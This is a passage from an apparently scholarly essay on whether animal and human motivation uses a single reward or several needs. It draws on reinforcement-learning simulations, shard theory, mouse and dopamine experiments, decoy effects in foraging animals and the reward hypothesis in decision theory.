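A reward that copied fitness would depend on hunger alone, so the two numbers in each row would be the same. Many reward functions did better than the best of these copies, and all of them penalised thirst in a hungry animal. The ideal penalty was 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05. The size mattered a great deal, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals spent too little time eating. (The researchers left the bottom row out of this comparison because the animals were so rarely free of hunger.)

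In principle, an animal could learn from food alone that it must drink before it can eat. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward based on fitness would be enough if animals lived long enough in a stable world and had a learning method sure to find the best behaviour. Built-in rewards compensate when these conditions don't hold, much as a liking for food compensates for mistaken beliefs about famine in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

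Their own experiments extend this to curiosity. In one, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. One worm is at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. It plans its route from what it has learned about the world, but doesn't take into account where it has just looked.

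When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. It usually got stuck because it expected food in places where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward function, the bird ate about 409. That function put most of its weight on exploring, with 0.989 for novelty and 0.147 for eating. An action counted as novel if the bird had not recently taken it in the same place.

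In another experiment, the animals had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of their lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions made it slightly less unpleasant for a hungry animal to have a box half open. The animals therefore practised opening the empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared.

These results could explain why the rats crossed electrified grids to explore and the monkeys worked at puzzles for no reward. Natural selection could have made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped the animals' ancestors, so the animals need not have had a bodily deficit or learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that food and play differ only in how directly they relate to evolutionary success.

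Sex may also need its own reward. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulation in which agents decided when to reproduce. When their reward depended only on energy, they learned to lose interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. A separate reward for mating solved the problem. Batali and Grundy (1996) had already argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal's inborn way of evaluating its actions has to evolve along with the actions.

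The experiments by Singh's group support both sides of the dispute between one objective and many. The best reward functions contained several needs, as evolutionary psychologists would expect, and they differed from fitness even though the researchers selected only for fitness. But the researchers tried only functions that produced a single number, so the results can't show that one learning signal works better than several. The results also suggest that no list of motives is best for every animal, since a bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need curiosity less.

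### How much the genome has to specify

Steven Byrnes applies the same division between built-in rewards and learning to the human brain. In his model, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits that detect particular things and mark them as good or bad, and the cortex is a general learner that uses these marks. Byrnes thinks the human midbrain probably has genetically specified detectors for scuttling spiders, slithering snakes and faces. If a toddler sees a snake in long grass, her midbrain might produce a burst of fear, and her cortex would then learn to dread the grass, the path to it and eventually the word "snake".

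Byrnes therefore expects learning to explain some traits that evolutionary psychologists consider inborn. People learn in similar ways and have similar reward circuits and, in some respects, similar childhoods, so they may learn similar things and even store them in the same part of the cortex. If he is right, finding a trait in the same part of every adult's brain isn't enough to show that the genome specifies it.

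Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives learning a larger role. Pope and Turner illustrate it with a baby who drinks from a pouch of juice. Sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice. The baby then reaches for the next pouch it sees. Later it learns to fetch a pouch that is out of reach, and then to work out where one might be. The result is a *shard*, a learned set of tendencies that becomes active in certain situations and favours plans that led to juice in the past. An adult has many shards, for things such as friends, praise and winning arguments. Pope and Turner compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat, and don't think of shards as little people inside the head.

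Turner says that shard theory owes much to Byrnes and that he knows of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagree. But their emphasis differs. Byrnes stresses that the inborn reward circuits are complicated, and denies that they are few or crude. One of shard theory's authors accepted a reader's summary that human values come from a simple, general way of learning plus some inborn nudges towards things like friendship and eating when hungry. On this view, most of what people care about is a by-product of those nudges and of people's experiences.

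The two theories also differ about how the brain makes choices. Byrnes proposes one final common pathway, while Pope and Turner describe many shards that "bid" for and against plans. A single reward system trains all the shards, but each favours its own kind of outcome. If bids differ in strength, however, the brain must have some way to compare them, which raises the same question as Miller's contest between hunger and fear.

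Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't connect a person's idea of death directly to fear. Each brain learns the idea for itself and may store it in a different place, so the genome would have trouble finding it, just as it is hard to find where a trained artificial network stores information about trees. The genome can only connect fear to things it can build a detector for, such as pain or a looming shape, so the rest has to be learned.

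Miller objects that this is a blank-slate theory, in which a few crude rewards produce everything a person wants. He says the same argument would imply that genes could not build a spine, a heart or a retina, since the genome can't scan those either. The genome doesn't have to scan them, because a mutation that slightly changes the body or brain spreads if the change helps. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and Miller counts this as a fear of death built into the body.

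Turner replies that Miller has answered a different question. He accepts that selection has made people afraid when death seems likely, but denies that the genome can specify a circuit that is active when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of dying in the abstract, and an adult's desire for banknotes must come from learning. An argument about how selection works can't show whether an adult's fear of death is innate, like the blink reflex, or learned, like the desire for banknotes.

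Miller answers that the genome only has to guide development so that the right fears reliably appear in a normal environment. This is close to what Tooby and colleagues mean by "innate", and Turner's position allows it too. But Miller and Turner still disagree about how much development limits what selection can build. Miller thinks animals' success at handling predators, mates and offspring shows that it hardly does. Turner thinks researchers would probably overlook the limits. Suppose frogs learned that a certain current was deadly, but selection had no way to give them a special fear of it. A biologist would see the fears that frogs do have and never notice the missing one.

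A motive can be heritable without being built in. In twin studies, genes account for part of the variation in political attitudes, even though people have to learn what a political party is. Genes could influence these attitudes by changing how parts of the brain learn, or how strongly certain rewards affect a person.

Aversion to incest would be a better test, because a child has to learn who her brother is, and the genome can't specify in advance where her brain will store what she learns about him. If seeing her mother nurse him makes her find him unattractive later in life, something has connected an inborn cue to her learned idea of a particular person. Pope and Turner would have to find the rewards or punishments that taught her the aversion, and none is obvious, especially for unrelated children who grow up together without a taboo. Byrnes can add another inborn circuit to his list,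 but he would still have to explain how it picks out the right person.

Garcia's rats pose another problem for both theories. Their inborn bias affects which cue they associate with a bad event, so a longer list of rewards would not explain it.

### Whether the reward is what the agent wants

A baby that has learned from sugar may want juice without wanting the reward signal that trained it. Turner argues that this is generally true, because reward strengthens whatever led to it, and what a person wants depends on which tendencies it has strengthened. If so, even a complete description of someone's reward circuits would not be a list of their goals. One critic, who worked for many years on the brain's reward system, replies that this is true only of learners that can't reflect, since a person who understands what produces reward could make reward itself the goal.

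Singh and colleagues note that animals that lack nothing will still work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain. These animals seem to want the learning signal itself, but Turner's account would also predict this behavior, because the stimulation would reinforce lever-pressing whether or not the animal had any idea of reward.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) thinks that theories of reward give it two roles. A reward has to be simple enough for inborn circuits to produce, so that it can train behaviour, but it is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. If reward is the inborn signal, then science and love are only ways to get more of it, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the achievement of a person's goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children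 thrive, then we need to know where those goals came from. The natural answer is that they were learned, but learning needs a target of its own.

His solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about what is worth having. The brain uses light on the retina to work out how far away an object is, but it represents the distance, not the light. In the same way, sweetness is a sign that something is good. The mind tries to estimate a quantity he calls basic value. Reward signals are one source of information about it, and reasoning is another. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite.

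An agent like this can still learn by the usual methods, and its estimates will settle on basic value if the signals are right on average. The estimates would be wrong if, for example, basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal followed sugar. Keramati and Gutkin's proof has the same weakness, since it holds only if taste gives an unbiased estimate of what food does for the body.

It is less clear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by what it does in the mind, as a single quantity that moves a person to act in proportion to its size. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate. In the sugar example, the signal is misleading by the standard of health, but he gives no general standard for weighing health against pleasure or friendship. His definition also assumes that people compare their options on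 one scale, so his theory can't be evidence that they do.

De Font-Reaulx and Turner both expect that someone might refuse to press a button that produced nothing but reward. De Font-Reaulx's reason is that the signal would be false evidence, like an optical illusion, while Turner's is that the person's existing values concern other things. They differ more over what would happen to someone who knew this and pressed the button anyway. If a reward signal is only evidence, a person who knows it is false should be able to discount it. But if it directly strengthens whatever came before it, each press should make the next one more likely, whatever the person believes. Compulsive scrolling through bad news, which de Font-Reaulx mentions, seems to fit the second account better, because people often carry on although they know it does them no good. He can reply, however, that illusions also persist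 after we understand them, and that people do sometimes stop scrolling.

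## What brains and choices show when needs compete

A man who is equally hungry and thirsty and stands halfway between food and drink seems to have no reason to move either way. Aristotle raised this puzzle, and later philosophers replaced the man with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

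The researchers kept the mice short of food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts at equal distances from the mouth. One spout delivered water and the other a liquid food, salted so that it would do little to relieve thirst. One smell signalled that the mouse would get a drop from whichever spout it licked first, and a second smell signalled that neither spout would deliver anything. Each mouse continued for hundreds of trials, until it no longer wanted food or water. The main results come from 15 mice and 22 sessions.

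The mice chose the same spout many times in a row, switched suddenly and then stayed with the other one. The lengths of these bouts fit a process in which each choice has about a 6 per cent chance of ending the bout, so the average bout is about 16 choices long. The mice did not follow any of three simpler patterns. A mouse that put food before water would eat until it was full and only then drink. A mouse that always served its larger need would make the two needs equal and then alternate regularly. A mouse without a strategy would choose at random.

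A mouse was more likely to choose water the thirstier it was relative to its hunger, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Even when the two needs were about equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Richman and colleagues measured thirst by counting how many more drops of water the mouse drank before it stopped. This measure describes thirst from the outside, and it comes from the same choices it is supposed to explain.

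A more direct test used light to activate neurons that respond to a lack of water. In mice that were hungry but not thirsty, ten seconds of this artificial thirst sometimes made them switch from food to water and sometimes had no visible effect. The mice could keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. The test used only two mice, which were stimulated 69 times in total.

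The researchers also recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in seven mice. In the second before a smell arrived, when the mouse could not know which smell would come or when, about a fifth of the neurons already carried information about its next choice. Their combined activity predicted the choice accurately, except just before the mouse switched between food and water. The mouse had therefore usually settled on one or the other before it could get either.

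### A goal that drifts between hollows

Richman and colleagues describe the state of these neurons as a ball on a landscape with three hollows, one each for food, water and other needs. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. The ball tends to roll downhill, but random knocks push it about, and sometimes they carry it over a ridge into another hollow. Its position when the smell arrives determines which spout the mouse licks. In a slightly simplified form, the landscape is

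height = −log(s × thirst × W + s × hunger × F + O)

where W, F and O are bell-shaped curves that peak at the centres of the water, food and other hollows. In each small step of time,

change in position = g × downhill slope + n × random knock.

The researchers fitted three numbers to the mice's choices: g for the pull of the landscape, n for the strength of the knocks, and s for the size of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. The mouse switches constantly if the knocks are too strong and gets stuck if the pull is too strong.

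The model predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it has to wait between choices, even if its needs stay the same, because the ball has more time to wander. The mice did this, although the data are scattered. Just before a switch, neural activity also became less predictive of the next choice. The model reproduced this too, even though the researchers had fitted it only to behaviour.

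Defenders of a common currency can point out that the formula multiplies hunger and thirst by the same factor. If we leave out the third hollow, doubling both needs lowers the whole landscape evenly, so its slopes stay the same. Doubling thirst alone makes it easier to leave the food hollow. The balance between food and water therefore depends on the ratio of thirst to hunger, which makes sense only if both are on one scale.

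But the model never computes a value for each spout and selects the higher one. The ball's movement depends only on the slope at its current position and on chance. Miller could fairly say that such a mouse has no master utility function when it chooses, even though an observer can describe its long-run habits with one formula.

The experiment counts against a rule that the stronger need always takes control, because mice often kept eating when they were thirstier than they were hungry. It also counts against the idea that mice compare the two needs afresh on every trial. A model with fresh comparisons could include a bonus for repeating the last choice, which would explain the long bouts. The bonus would have to fade with time to explain why waiting makes a switch more likely, and it would also have to be detectable in brain activity before the smell arrives.

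The results can't show whether needs add up, because each spout served only one need. In the gazelle's case, hunger and thirst both pulled it towards the meadow. To test whether needs add up, one could offer a hungry and thirsty mouse plain water from one spout and equally thirst-quenching milk from the other. The mouse should strongly prefer the milk if it adds its needs, but take either if its current goal is simply to drink.

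### Hunger against mating, fighting and fear

Hunger and thirst both end with swallowing something, but *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues, 2019) set hunger against social motives. Sixteen male mice, each in its own cage, spent 20 minutes with food, with a female ready to mate, or with both. The researchers tested every male when it was well fed and after 18 and 48 hours without food. They also tested well-fed males during or just after stimulation of their AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger.

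Hungrier males spent less time mating when there was food in the cage, but when there was none, they spent about as much time mating as well-fed males did. So hunger does not simply switch off the motive to mate, and the starved males were not just weak or saving energy. The female's presence reduced how much the males ate at every level of hunger, and they made up for some of it once she had gone.

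Very hungry males also fought less with a male intruder, mainly when food was present, but the intruder hardly changed how much they ate. Burnett and colleagues suggest that eating changed so little because fights take less time than mating. A mouse has only 20 minutes and cannot mate while it eats, so more of one usually means less of the other. This trade-off would appear whether the mouse weighed eating against mating on one scale or one motive at a time had full control, with hunger taking control more often in a starved mouse.

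The researchers also put mice into a cage that an unfamiliar male had marked as his territory, while he was away. Female visitors ate less than they did at home, but the hungry ones still ate more than the well-fed ones. Male visitors nearly stopped eating, however hungry they were. When the owner was present, only one male visitor ate as much as a tenth of a gram. The males resemble a gazelle whose fear shuts down its hunger, while the females' caution only reduced how much they ate.

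A common scale could explain both results if a strange male's territory is much more dangerous to another male than to a female. Weakening the owner's scent in steps would help test this. If males weigh food against danger, the hungriest should start eating again at a stronger scent than the others. If fear switches off eating regardless of hunger, they should all start again at about the same scent strength.

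### Hunger and the dopamine response to food

Hunger could strengthen the brain's response to signs of any reward, as in Clark Hull's theory, where all needs feed one general drive. Or it could strengthen the response only to signs of food. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. One tone signaled that food was available at one port, and another signaled that water was available at a second port.

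After a night without food, 11 mice completed 68 per cent of the food trials and 29 per cent of the water trials. After a night without water, they completed 28 per cent and 70 per cent. The combined activity of their dopamine neurons followed the same pattern. These are the average peaks after each tone, in standard deviations:

| | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry mice | 7.58 | 4.62 |
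| Thirsty mice | 4.41 | 8.40 |

In hungry mice, 72 per cent of 84 neurons responded to both tones, as did 62 per cent of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

The researchers then gave well-fed mice a drug that activated their AgRP neurons. The dopamine neurons' average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while their response to the water tone did not reliably change. (Elsewhere the preprint gives 13.53 instead of 6.05, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) If hunger simply made the dopamine neurons more excitable, their response to the water tone should have risen too. Hunger therefore probably acts on the information about food before it reaches these neurons.

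This result counts against a single general drive and against entirely separate dopamine systems for food and water. It fits theories in which many built-in needs feed one learning signal. But each trial offered only food or only water, so it does not show that mice choose by comparing the two responses. The researchers also did not test mice that were hungry and thirsty at once. According to Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic formula, adding hunger to thirst should make water less rewarding, so the response to the water tone should fall.

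### A shared scale in the human brain

The main evidence from people comes from brain scans. Sripada points to the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and receives much of the brain's dopamine, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Activity in both regions rises with the expected value of what a person sees, for things as different as food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people trade some of these things against each other.

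The last finding is the most important evidence for a common scale. If equal responses in a brain region to a snack and a sum of money predict that the person will be indifferent between them, the region seems to represent the value of both in the same units. A response to both food and money would not be enough to show this, because a region could respond to both just because they attract attention.

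Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2011 with people who had gone without food and water. The participants chose between safe and risky offers of money, food or water, and some did so during a brain scan. The hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex mainly that of money. The striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked both, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex clearly represented them on a shared scale that a person could use to choose between them. This looks like specialised systems converging on a final common pathway, as Byrnes expects.

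Brain scans, however, can't show whether the same neurons respond to both food and money. The smallest unit of a scan contains a very large number of neurons, so if some responded only to food and their neighbours only to money, the scan would show one region that responds to both. Scans also can't show that the signal causes the choice. It might instead help the person learn, or reflect a choice already made elsewhere in the brain. Rat experiments on a nearby region have produced conflicting evidence about which of these roles its value signals play.

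The goods in these studies are also easier to compare than the needs a gazelle has to weigh. People often buy food, so they have practice putting a price on a snack. Evidence that a brain region values snacks and cash on a common scale would not show that the same region compares hunger with fear of a predator.

### Differences between dopamine neurons

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, every dopamine neuron would broadcast the same prediction error. Researchers have found many differences between these neurons, but some are compatible with learning from a single number.

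*Reward Bases* reports that some dopamine neurons track errors in predicting one type of reward more than another. It proposes a learner that stores a separate value for each type and combines them according to its current needs. Suppose an animal has learned that a thicket is worth 6 for food and 1 for water, and a stream 2 for food and 5 for water (the numbers are invented). When it is only hungry, it compares 6 with 2 and goes to the thicket. If it later becomes only thirsty, it compares 1 with 5 and goes to the stream without new learning. An animal that had learned only one total for each place while hungry would keep going to the thicket until it relearned the values from experience.

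This learner has several learning signals but compares its options on one scale when it chooses. An actor-critic, by contrast, learns from one number and chooses without giving each action a value. Evidence of separate signals for food and water is therefore not evidence against a common scale when choosing.

Researchers still disagree about how separate the signals are. *Reward Bases* found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded to signs of one type of reward and to signs of the other, while Mamaligas and colleagues found a clear correlation when the signs were tones. Both cite an experiment in which food or water in the gut affected largely separate groups of dopamine neurons. Mamaligas and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons may follow different rules for signals from outside and inside the body.

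Other dopamine responses don't seem to concern value at all. According to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, dopamine neurons in rats and people respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value. If an animal expects a drink worth 5 and gets another drink worth 5, the error in value is 0, so a pure value signal should not change. The response could help the animal learn which reward to expect. It would need to know this to value a particular drink less after having too much of it.

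The *feature-specific prediction error* model is an attempt to keep a single learning signal despite this variety. It is based on recordings of dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on both sides of a corridor, and a mouse got a reward for turning towards the side with more of them. Along the way, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it faced and others to towers on one side, but nearly all of them responded when the reward came.

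In the model, the brain describes a situation by many features, each of which predicts part of the coming reward. A dopamine neuron receives information about only some of the features, so its error reflects only their share of the prediction, plus an equal share of any reward:

error for one feature = reward ÷ number of features + change in what that feature predicts

In a simple example with no discounting, two neurons each receive half the reward, and one predicts reward from a tower while the other predicts it from the mouse's position. A reward of 4 arrives as the tower prediction rises by 3 and the position prediction falls by 1. The neurons' errors are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 − 1 = 1. They add up to 6, the same error that one neuron with all the information would have computed (4 + 3 − 1). If the dopamine from both neurons mixes before it changes any connections, the animal learns from a single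 number.

A tower on the side that is already ahead makes a correct turn more likely, while a tower on the other side makes one less likely. The model therefore also predicts that dopamine neurons that respond to towers will respond more to the first kind. They did so in the recordings, which shows that they were not simply detecting towers. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal for particular visual features that also fits the model, although the signal may come from a different part of the brain than the one in the model.

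It is less certain that dopamine combines different needs into one signal. Each dopamine neuron branches widely, which makes a single shared message plausible. But *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows in a simulation that even an unspecific projection could deliver a usable list of separate errors. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) accept that the original prediction-error theory was probably too simple but defend a revised version.

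Even if the errors stay separate, the features in the maze describe where the mouse is and what it sees, not its needs. A mouse with a hundred features and one source of reward would have very varied dopamine neurons but only one motive. Differences between neurons support the idea of separate learning signals for separate motives only if they follow the type of reward, as in *Reward Bases*.

### Choices that change with irrelevant options

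A customer who prefers tea to coffee should not switch to coffee when cocoa is added to the menu. If each option has a fixed value on one scale, adding a third option can't change which of the first two is worth more. Decision theorists call this requirement the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and several animals violate it.

Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly offered wild rufous hummingbirds two types of artificial flower, one with more nectar and one with sweeter nectar. When the researchers added a third type that was worse than one of the others, the birds' preference between the original two changed. In 2002, Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith reported similar effects in honeybees choosing between flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar, and in grey jays that had to go further into a tube to get more raisins. In both species, the inferior option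 shifted choices towards the option it most resembled. Waite also found that grey jays had preferences that did not form an order. The jays preferred one raisin to two that were further away, and those two to three that were further still, but did not prefer the one to the three.

These findings are a problem for describing the animals with a fixed value for each flower or raisin. They are less of a problem for Sripada's mechanistic currency, whose values can shift from one choice to the next. His example is a choice between job applicants. Suppose half the selectors attend mainly to personality and choose A, and the other half attend mainly to work ethic and choose B. Then a new applicant, S, who is almost the same as A, is added. The first half now split between A and S, so A falls to about 25 per cent while B stays at 50 per cent, even though each selector can be adding up value on one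 scale throughout.

But if attention alone explained these choices, a new option would take choices away from the option it resembles. In the bees and jays, adding an inferior option instead increased choices of the option it resembled. To explain such cases, multi-attribute decision field theory, the model Sripada cites, needs another process by which similar options inhibit each other.

A simple rule with no common scale also produces the decoy effect. A bird could compare flowers in pairs on sweetness and nectar, then choose the flower with the most wins. Flower A is sweeter than flower B but has less nectar, so each has one win. A third flower, D, is slightly less sweet than A but sweeter than B, and has less nectar than either. A beats D on both traits and B beats it only on nectar, so A now has three wins and B has two. The bird chooses A without working out how much sweetness makes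 up for less nectar. The decoy effect therefore rules out fixed values but fits both a changing common scale and a rule that uses only rankings. Making A much sweeter, without changing how the flowers rank on either trait, could separate the two explanations. A's value should rise if it depends on amounts, but its count of wins would stay the same.

### The effects of present and past hunger

Some of these inconsistencies may come from the way researchers test animals. A person can read a description of three options, but a bird has to try each one repeatedly. If the third option gives less food, the bird gets hungrier during the experiment, and a hungrier bird may have different preferences.

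Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik showed in 2004 that this can happen in starlings. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices between the other two when it also changed how hungry they were. When the researchers removed the difference in hunger, the effect disappeared. The choices of the hummingbirds, bees and jays are therefore evidence against a common scale only if their hunger was the same with and without the extra option, though the starling result does not show that hunger explains those choices. Hunger also needs to be kept constant in the exchange-rate test.

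The effect of past hunger on choice is harder to explain away. Kacelnik's group taught starlings about one food source when they were hungry and another when they had recently eaten. The birds later preferred the source they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Pompilio and Kacelnik found in 2005 that starlings could prefer that source even when they had to wait longer there for the same food.

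A single learning signal predicts this mistake. Under the homeostatic formula, food gives a larger reward when the animal is hungrier. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the same meal gave a reward of 5 when the starling was hungry and 3 when it was not. If the bird stores and later compares those numbers, it prefers the source where it ate while hungry, although both offer the same meal. An animal that stored the amount of food at each source and multiplied it by its present hunger would have no preference.

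The starlings' choices therefore favour the theory that animals use stored rewards over the theory that they work out values afresh from their needs, at least for these choices. Both theories allow a common scale at the moment of choice. Both sources offered only food, so we can't tell from these results whether starlings also compare food with water or safety in this way.

### When inconsistent choices are the best ones

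An animal can also look inconsistent because the experimenter has misunderstood its situation. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston argued in 2014 that an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can have circular preferences and can be influenced by options it does not take. In the wild each choice is one of many, though an experimenter may treat it as isolated. The options available now also help predict what will be available soon, because some food disappears quickly and some remains or returns.

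A small example shows how this works. A bird has time for two meals, one after the other. An insect is worth 4 and will be gone if the bird does not take it first. A piece of fruit is worth 5, and if the bird leaves it until second, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will still be there. When these are the only options, the totals are:

insect first: 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6

fruit first: 5 + 0 = 5

The bird should take the insect. Now add some seeds, worth 3, which will certainly still be there for the second meal:

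insect first: 4 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.8

fruit first: 5 + 3 = 8

The bird should now take the fruit. (Taking the seeds first would bring only 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.) An observer who recorded only the first meal would see the bird switch from insect to fruit when seeds are available, even though it never takes the seeds first. Yet in both cases the bird does whatever brings it the most food. It is choosing between sequences of two meals, and its preferences over those sequences are consistent.

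This argument is a good reply to the claim that context effects show animals do not maximise one quantity. But it is easy to misuse, because an observer who is free to redescribe the animal's options can make almost any choice look optimal. It therefore needs independent evidence about how long different foods last. An experimenter could remove the seeds after the first choice and give the bird time to learn that they will not be there for a second meal. A flexible bird should then go back to taking the insect. If it did not, it might be following a habit that served its ancestors well, so the result would not show whether the habit was once the best policy.

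The argument also doesn't show that a bird adds up the values of foods. A bird could make the same choices without knowing what any of the foods is worth, by following the rule "take the insect, unless there are seeds to fall back on". The two kinds of bird would choose differently if the seeds were worth 2 instead of 3. The insect would then bring 4 + 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 and the fruit would bring 5 + 2 = 7, so a bird that compares totals would take the insect, while a bird that follows the rule would still take the fruit.

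## When several goals can be written as one utility function

A bird that compares totals and a bird that follows a rule about seeds may choose the same food for months. Decision theorists mostly set aside how the brain makes the choice and ask which sets of preferences a single function could describe. Some goals fit no such function. An agent with one of those goals has several objectives in a stronger sense than an animal whose hunger and thirst use separate circuits.

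### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories. A history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. Since an agent can rarely be sure how things will turn out, it also needs preferences over gambles, such as a 90 per cent chance of one history and a 10 per cent chance of another. Their theorem involves five conditions:

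- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the gazelle likes grass at least as much as leaves, and leaves at least as much as bark, it likes grass at least as much as bark.
- *Independence.* Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. If the gazelle prefers the meadow to the hillside, it also prefers a coin toss between meadow and forest to a coin toss between hillside and forest.
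- *Continuity.* If the gazelle ranks the meadow above the hillside and the hillside above the desert, there is some gamble between meadow and desert that it likes exactly as much as the hillside.
- *Timing.* What happens in one step can make everything after it count for less, but it can't reverse the order of two possible futures.

Independence in this sense concerns gambles. The independence of irrelevant alternatives, which hummingbirds and honeybees violate, concerns adding an option to a menu.

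John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet the first four conditions exactly when some utility function represents them. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five exactly when a *Markov* reward fits them, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. The utility of a history then has the form

utility = reward for the first step + γ × utility of the rest

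where the discount factor γ can differ from step to step.

A gazelle that wants a varied diet breaks the timing condition. It prefers leaves in the evening if it ate grass in the morning, and grass if it ate leaves. A reward that depends only on the evening meal can't produce both preferences. The problem disappears if the gazelle can sense what is in its stomach, because eating leaves after grass and eating leaves after leaves are then different steps and can earn different rewards.

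Preferences that meet only the first four conditions can still be represented by a looser kind of reward. Each step's reward is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent, or whoever hands out the reward, may have to remember everything that has happened.

None of the five conditions limits how many things an agent can care about. A gazelle could rank histories by giving 3 points per unit of food, 2 per unit of water and 4 per hour with its calf, and subtracting 200 if it is killed. Four mechanisms with different triggers might produce these four concerns, but the ranking would still meet the first four conditions, and the fifth as well with a suitable record of the gazelle's state. A long list of specialised motives is therefore no evidence against a single utility function.

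People often violate these conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it. This distinction is reasonable when an engineer writes down what a machine should achieve. It helps less with animals, because researchers infer an animal's goals mainly from its behaviour, and if they attribute every inconsistency to poor execution, no behaviour could show the theory to be wrong.

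### A limit on risk

Some goals do break the conditions. Suppose a gazelle wants as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk of death at or below 0.1, and prefers any plan within the limit to any plan outside it. It has these options:

| Plan | Expected food | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: graze near the lions | 10 | 0.2 |
| B: graze at the edge | 4 | 0.1 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
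| Coin toss between A and home | 5 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss between B and home | 2 | 0.05 |

Plan A exceeds the limit, so the gazelle prefers B. But both coin tosses are within the limit, so the gazelle prefers the one with A, which brings more food. Mixing each plan with the same third option has reversed the gazelle's preference, which violates independence.

The gazelle's preferences also violate continuity. It likes the coin toss between A and home better than B, and B better than A. Continuity requires some mixture of that coin toss with A to be exactly as good as B, but none is, because even a tiny extra chance of A pushes the risk above 0.1. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that one reward generally can't replace a goal with such limits.

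Subtracting a penalty for risk doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the gazelle scores each plan as food − w × risk. If w is below 50, A scores highest and the gazelle always goes near the lions. If w is above 50, it always stays home. At exactly 50, A and home both score 0, and tossing a coin between them also scores 0. No weight makes the coin toss the single best plan. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) state more generally that an agent maximising a scalar reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while an agent with a limit may have to randomise.

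The gazelle's goal can also make it abandon its plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose it decides to toss the coin, and the toss comes up for grazing near the lions. Plan A now carries a risk of 0.2, which is over the limit, so the gazelle prefers B. To stick to the plan, it would have to count the safety of staying home, even though it is no longer going to stay home. Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to accept than giving up independence in general. They propose a further condition, *sequential consistency*, under which the best way to continue doesn't depend on what could have happened but didn't.

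### Do animals have such limits?

Hamidi and Deacon think that living things have goals of this kind. They accept that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, since Keramati and Gutkin's formula already combines several drives into one number, and an agent can treat its changing priorities as part of its state. They think the difficulty comes from the form of the drives. Temperature, acidity and salt balance all have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep each within bounds rather than maximise it. They compare this to gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk.

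But a lethal limit differs from a limit on average risk. A utility function can give every survivable temperature the same number and every lethal one −200. An animal with this function keeps its temperature within bounds, and it satisfies independence because it averages utility over the possible outcomes. Independence fails only if the animal refuses to let its average risk exceed a fixed amount, whatever it would gain.

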